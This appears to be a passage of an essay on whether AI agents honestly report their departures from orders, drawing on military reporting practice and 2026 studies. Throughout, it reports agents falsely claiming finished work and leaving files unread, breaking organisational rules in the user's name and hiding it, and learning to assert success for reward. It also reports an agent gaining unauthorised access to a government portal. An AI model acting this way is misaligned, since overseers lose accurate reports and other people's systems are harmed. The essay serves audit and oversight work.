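The reason for this rule also applies to agents, since the shop owner will go on using a list she believes is clean. The usual excuses for a late report are much weaker for an agent, which isn't under fire and can write a message in a second. The War Office's "at once" therefore suits an agent better than the American "when able".

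Telling everyone affected is harder. A coding agent that rewrites a shared function affects other agents working on the same program and programmers whose names it may not know. It may not have permission to contact them, and an unexpected message can itself do harm. In 2025 OpenAI counted sending an email as a side effect that a model had to control. The agent should therefore tell its principal, name the people it thinks the change will affect, and leave a note where they will see it, such as in the project's record of changes. The principal can then decide whether to write to them.

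OpenAI's 2025 rule "Control and communicate side effects" asked models to document their actions clearly and outline how to reverse them. OpenAI placed the rule at root level, which meant that neither users nor developers could override it. Infobae reports that it is now a user-level principle. If the levels still work as they did in 2025, a user can now explicitly relax it. This makes sense when the effects fall only on her, for example if she doesn't want to hear about every file the agent renames. But she shouldn't waive the notice for a colleague whose work the agent has changed, just as a colonel shouldn't waive a report that the company next to the hill needs.

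Anthropic asks Claude to be open with its principals about its reasoning and about anything that matters for safety. It considers it dishonest for Claude to hand over a worse result while pretending otherwise. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so, though it need not always give its reasons.

These rules cover honesty in general more fully than they cover the contents of a report. The vehicle's messages in Hepworth and colleagues' story show why the contents matter. After the first message fails, the second reads, "Communications dead-zone – executing immediately to buy back deviation time". A commander who received only that message couldn't mark the vehicle on his map, because it doesn't give the new route or arrival time. Both messages go only to him, although the surgeons at the hospital need to know that their patient will be late. Like the captain's report, an agent's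 report should let the principal correct her own plan.

An agent that works all night can make hundreds of small changes, and a principal who gets a message about each one is likely to miss the important ones. The vehicle's 5% trigger is a sensible solution. The principal sets a threshold, and the agent puts changes above it at the top of its report and logs the rest. The threshold should depend on how hard a change is to undo and whom it affects, as well as on its size. Deleting one line of a customer list is a small change, but that customer may provide most of the principal's income.

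### The superior stays answerable

A commander may delegate authority but not responsibility. His subordinate also answers for how he used that authority, so in an army both can be at fault. Nichols argues that an AI agent cannot be held answerable in this way, because it has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. He concludes that when tasks pass down a chain of agents, the whole burden stays with the commander who fielded them.

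That is fair to a commander who chose, tested and limited his agents as Nichols wants. Nichols would have units keep every model version, order, agent tasking and human intervention, so that an investigator could later find out who decided what. It is less fair to the shop owner, who bought a product and can't examine how it works. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting a person into a chain of agents just to take the blame for results that person has no real control over. They suggest requiring an agent, at set points in a long chain, either to accept full liability for everything further down or to stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An agent can't pay damages, so in practice the company that operates it would have to accept the liability, which would give somebody able to fix the agent a reason to do so.

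An agent has no career to protect, so it lacks the captain's motive for concealing a failed march. But if its developers reward reports of success more than honest reports of failure during training, it can learn to conceal failures too. Tomašev and colleagues propose public records of each agent's reliability and deposits that it forfeits for bad work. These would put pressure on the firms that operate agents, but their effect on what an agent does in the middle of a task depends on how those firms respond.

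When copies of a model share a fault, the developer can correct it in all of them with one new version, provided the operators install it. This is an advantage over an army, which has to correct its captains one by one.

Answerability matters even more if an agent can't refuse. Nichols removes his models' built-in refusals, which he thinks vendors added to limit liability or satisfy a foreign government. For military use, he would have engineers train the models on the law of war and certifying officials test them before release. But a captain who won't shoot prisoners protects them even when his commander and the lawyers have failed. An agent without its refusals doesn't provide that protection unless the new training restores it, so the commander has to answer for the legality of everything the agent does.

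According to Nichols, a U.S. national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, so that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". Nichols thinks "respect" implies a choice between following a rule and breaking it, and that only a subordinate has that choice. But the phrase could equally describe a weapon that cannot act outside its limits.

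The existing directive dates from 2023. According to Hepworth and colleagues, how it applies to a system depends on whether the system can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Nichols does not report how far the rewrite had got by the end of August, and no revised text had come to light by December 2026, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. That version expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Unless the rewrite changes this, the directive will not cover the intelligence and cyber agents that Nichols wants officers to command first.

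## Checking whether AI agents report what they changed

Suppose the shop owner's agent keeps the two hundred telephone customers and sends her the message "The list is ready". That message gives her no reason to open the list. To find out whether her agent's reports are complete, she needs a second record of what it did, one that the agent didn't write and can't change. A colonel rarely has such a record of a captain's night on the hill. A computer can store every command an agent issues, so a principal can check an agent more thoroughly than an army can check its officers.

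### Setting the report against a log

The principal first saves the instructions and the authorised scope, and records the time of any later change. If the shop owner writes halfway through, "Yes, remove the duplicates too", the agent has permission from then on. An auditor who had only the first instruction would wrongly accuse it of exceeding its scope. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026) includes instructions for auditors that exempt anything the user asked for, however unwise, and any extension of the task that the user approved along the way.

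The software that runs an agent can log each tool call, such as opening a file or running a command, as the agent makes it. The principal should store this log where the agent has no permission to write, and include the calls of any subagents, the agents to which the first one delegates part of the work. She also needs copies of the affected data from before and after, because an agent can write a short program that changes five hundred records, and the log may contain only the command that started the program. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents break workplace rules. They kept their audit logs on a server separate from the agent's work computer, and counted a rule as broken if either the log or the final state of the data showed it.

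Someone then goes through the log and lists the departures, preferably before reading the agent's report, because the report would draw attention to whatever it mentions. Under the November instructions, the auditor extracts every action and every important assumption and labels each one, for example as part of the request, necessary side work, an expansion of scope or a destructive shortcut. Because a log can't show why an agent did something, the list will mix departures in the military sense with mistakes and plain violations. The principal needs to hear about all of them.

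Finally, the shop owner checks whether the report discloses each item on the list. A commander can test a captain's report by using it to mark the company's position on his map, and she can test the agent's report in a similar way. She can correct her picture of the customer list if the agent writes "I kept 200 customers who order by telephone." If it writes "I cleaned up the list in line with your goals," she can't, and she should count that departure as unreported.

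### A worked count

Suppose a principal checks 200 runs of an agent in this way. The log contains a departure in 40 of them. The agent reported 30 of these departures, and in 6 other runs it reported a departure that never happened.

| | Agent reported a departure | Agent reported none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log contains a departure | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Log contains none | 6 | 154 | 160 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

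The agent reported 30 of the 40 departures (75%). Of its 36 reports of a departure, 30 (83%) were true. Somebody who read only the reports would count 36 departures, close to the real 40, but would miss 10 of the real ones. Of the 164 runs in which the agent reported no departure, about one in sixteen contained one.

The principal needs both percentages. An agent that announced a departure after every run would score 100% on the first, but only 20% of its announcements would be true, and she would soon stop reading them.

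Forty departures are too few to estimate the agent's reporting rate precisely. If they were independent, the true rate could be between about 60% and 86%. To know it within five points either way, the principal would need about 290 departures, or about 1,450 runs if the agent departs from its orders in one run out of five. She should also check what the ten hidden departures were, because ten renamed files matter less than one deleted table.

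A busy principal can't read 200 logs. If she reads only the 36 in which the agent announced something, she will find none of the hidden departures. Reading 30 logs chosen at random from the other 164 would give her an 88% chance of finding at least one.

### People, programs and models as checkers

Principals will want software to read most of the logs. The simplest software compares the outcome with a fixed rule, but outcomes reveal only some departures. In *ScopeBench* (2026), agents had to recover a secret string without breaking the limits set for the task. A mechanical check of the results caught only 227 of the 558 runs (41%) in which an agent broke those limits. In 46 of the missed runs, the agent had obtained the string by a forbidden action and then left it out of its answer. In most of the others, the agent broke the limits but didn't obtain the string. Similarly, checking only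 a captain's final position would miss a trip to a forbidden village and back.

The 331 come from a judge, here a language model that reads the records and gives a verdict, and judges make mistakes too. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used a model to decide whether the log supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 67% of the claims and the human reader for only 36%, so the researchers stopped drawing conclusions from the model's verdicts. Without the hand check, a principal would have believed that the log supported nearly twice as many of her agent's claims as it did.

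A model checks agents' reports much more accurately when it has better instructions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 409 reports with the logs behind them and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those that human annotators had marked, and 79% of its flags were correct. When they gave the same model a list of the ways agents typically misreport, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct.

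Yang's detector starts with the claims in a report and looks for evidence in the log. It can catch an agent that claims too much, but it can't catch a departure if the report makes no claim about it. A checker has to start from the log to find the ten hidden departures in the worked count.

### What reports of ordinary coding work contain

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took their sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded work by real developers with coding agents. The agents' final reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. This low share is less alarming given that the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A principal doesn't need to hear about every file the agent opened, but one who reads only the report depends on the agent to include the actions that matter.

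They also measured whether each agent's report was closer to its plan or to what it did. They reduced the stated plan, the log and the report to sequences of simple actions, such as reading, writing and running a program. They then calculated how much of the report's sequence appeared, in the same order, in the plan and in the log, and subtracted the log's share from the plan's. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but then downloads something instead, and reports that it read, edited and tested. All of the report matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log, so the difference is +0.33. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan.

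Across 2,327 sessions, the median lean towards the plan was zero, so agents' reports did not generally favour their plans. Reports leaned more towards the plan the further the agent had strayed from it (rank correlation 0.55), and were usually closer to the log when the agent had followed its plan exactly. Reports were therefore least faithful to events when the principal most needed to know what had changed.

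This measurement uses the agent's own plan, and an agent may drop a step of its plan without departing from anything its user asked. The categories are also coarse, and all the sessions are coding sessions, about 83% of them from one product, Claude Code. These limits make the strength of the effect uncertain, but its direction stayed the same when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich allowed for the lengths of the plan, log and report.

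Yang and colleagues drew a random sample from the same collection and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports, or 37%. They also studied 339 such claims that agents had admitted after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the user received nothing. The tests had in fact passed, so an inspector who checked only the tests would have missed the error.

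After a user objected, the median case took three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of the agent's recorded working time to settle. These figures cover only the false claims that someone noticed, so they don't measure the effects of unnoticed ones.

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 of the failures users reported (10.3%) were cases of an agent misstating what it had done. People post about failures that annoyed them, so this percentage shows only that the complaint is common.

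### Unfinished work reported as finished

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, followed nearly the same steps as the shop owner's audit. They asked twelve models to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a billing service, and to say how they had scoped the review. Every collection was small enough for the model to process at once. The researchers searched the logs, including those of subagents, for lines of text that occurred in only one file. If none of a file's unique lines had reached the agent, the agent had not read that file. A judge then compared the agent's final report with the list of unread files.

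Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). They disclosed the gap in 152 of those runs, explicitly claimed a complete review in 409, and said nothing about the gap in 213. The disclosure rate was 20%, compared with 75% in the worked count.

| Model | Runs with every file opened | Incomplete reviews | Incomplete reviews in which the agent disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
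| Claude Opus 5 | 39 of 100 | 61 | 25 (41%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 of 100 | 60 | 21 (35%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 of 100 | 53 | 13 (25%) |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 of 100 | 82 | 20 (24%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 40 | 40 | 6 (15%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 of 100 | 59 | 3 (5%) |
| All twelve models | 366 of 1,140 | 774 | 152 (20%) |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol finished the review about equally often, but when they didn't finish, Opus was eight times as likely to report it. How often an agent finishes its work is therefore a poor guide to whether it will report unfinished work.

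The measure is generous to the agents, since it counted a file as opened if they had read a single line. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything, so the false claims hid real failures. Skipping files and claiming a complete review is closer to what the American officers did when they signed for training that had not taken place than to a departure in the captain's sense. An agent that does this may still faithfully report a deliberate change of plan.

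*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test that gave fourteen combinations of model and software a shorter job, with a small program and a one-line instruction. Over 12 runs each, most of them never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. Twelve runs are too few to rule out a rate as high as 20%, but the contrast with the long reviews is large. Agents seem to misreport more when a task is long and tedious, which is also when a principal is least likely to check.

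Agents' reports that admit partial completion or failure appear to need less checking than those that claim completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the logs. The logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as 13%, but the result supports focusing checks on runs where the agent reports nothing unusual.

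### Rules that the principal can't waive

Some rules an agent must follow aren't in its instructions. In a test published in November 2026, Lee and colleagues built seven imaginary organisations with staff directories, internal documents and chat. A user gives the agent a task, such as paying a list of bills, and leaves. The finance procedure requires two signatures for each payment, and the payment tool shows that one bill has only one signature. The agent can't contact anyone who could sign, so it must either pay the bill and break the rule or leave it unpaid and say so.

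Lee and colleagues tested twelve models with openly available weights on 97 such scenarios. On average, the models broke a rule in 4.7% of runs when the user had stated it in the instructions, and in 32.2% when the same rule appeared only in an internal document. These averages rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the researchers told the agents to see the task through to completion and had the software send them back to work whenever they stopped early. Under this pressure, the rate for rules in documents ranged from 1% to 90% across individual models.

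The agents had seldom overlooked the rule. In 98% of these violations it had appeared on their screens before they started the task, and in a sample of 98 violations the agent had written it down in 87. They most often justified overriding it by citing the user's goal, which was an appeal to their principal's intent. But the user had no authority to waive a second signature, just as a colonel's purpose can't make an unlawful order lawful. Lee and colleagues found that the agents' final reports often did not disclose the violation.

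These percentages don't apply to everyday work, because Lee and colleagues designed every scenario so that an agent could finish the task only by breaking a rule. They also ran each combination of model, task and condition only once, and tested none of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In this test, an auditor who compared the log with only the user's message would miss the rules the agents broke most often, so the record of what an agent was authorised to do has to include the documents that govern the work.

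### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules asking their models to report honestly, and both test whether new models do so. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and the company acknowledges that Opus 5 may repeat a subagent's claims without verifying them. A principal whose agent uses subagents therefore also has to check the subagents' logs. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. Each company chooses its own categories and tests its own models, so readers can't easily compare the cards. Smyth's test allows a comparison because every model reviewed the same files.

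OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports two reasons given by Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI. The model pushed ahead without asking for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and keeping it from giving up too easily. Armies face the same problem when they encourage initiative.

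The rate of hidden departures is the departure rate multiplied by the fraction of departures the agent hides. In the worked count, the agent departed in 20% of runs and hid a quarter of the departures, so 5% of all runs contained a hidden departure. If an agent departed in 30% of runs and hid 40% of the departures, the figure would be 12%. OpenAI gave the press neither rate, so we can't calculate the figure for the real model.

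Yang and colleagues give an example of training that rewarded claims of success. A model trained to predict the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from the judge but not its accuracy.

One possible remedy, which OpenAI has worked on, is to train models to confess in a separate report which instructions they have broken. To see why a separate report could help, suppose, with invented numbers, that a trainer gives a model 10 points if a task looks finished, 2 if the model admits that it isn't, and none if the trainer catches it lying. The model then does better by lying unless the trainer catches more than 80% of lies. If the trainer instead gives 5 extra points for an accurate confession and never lowers the task score because of it, the model loses nothing by confessing.

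To score a confession, the trainer still needs a log or some other independent check of what the model did. A model can also confess only to breaking instructions it recognises it broke, so an agent that sincerely misread the shop owner's request would have nothing to confess. Confessions look more promising for violations like those Lee and colleagues found, where most of the agents had written down the rule before breaking it. But the model writes the confession just as it writes its ordinary report, so a principal would have to compare a sample of confessions with the log before relying on them.

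### Agents in military command

As of December 2026, no published test was known of whether AI agents in a military command post report their departures from orders. The closest work, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August, Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), reviews 240 documented testing practices and concludes that the record does not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. The question already matters in practice because in June 2026 the U.S. Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing.

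Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in use. They think that, of the three, agents weaken the argument most. An agent with a memory is no longer quite the system that testers examined a month earlier, and it may choose new sources and tools or work with subagents that nobody tested. If testers found that an agent disclosed 75% of its departures while sorting invoices, that would be weak evidence of how often an agent would disclose them while reading drone reports for a brigade commander as an enemy tries to mislead it.

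The experiments on office work suggest testing first whether agents report the work they skipped. A commander who asks an agent to read every report from a sector and gets a confident summary based on two-thirds of them has the same problem as the users in Smyth's reviews. He would probably notice it later than a programmer whose software fails.

Richard and colleagues think developers can still justify narrower claims. A tester could state how often one version of an agent disclosed its departures from orders when given fixed tools and one type of mission, and how much this varied between runs. They also want armies to keep monitoring agents in service, set an expiry date for test results, and name somebody responsible for what remains unknown.

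### Eighty-four days to a report

Even a perfect log of an agent's actions helps only if someone reads it and tells the people affected. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government had received no notification before 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

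Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on the Guardian and on OpenAI's own account, says that OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. The company took nearly four more weeks to tell the Australians. It explained that it had wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

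OpenAI could have sent a quick message first and explained later, as pilots do. One sentence in August naming the portal and the date would have been enough for the Australians to start checking their own systems. Those systems could also have raised the alarm, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why they hadn't.

OpenAI eventually sent its notice by email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Somebody read it on 11 September, but the agency did not pass it to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, until the 15th, or ask OpenAI for details until the 22nd. The War Office's rules on receiving reports suit this case too. A company whose agents can reach other people's computers needs to know whom to call about those computers, and their owners need somebody on duty who can act on the call.
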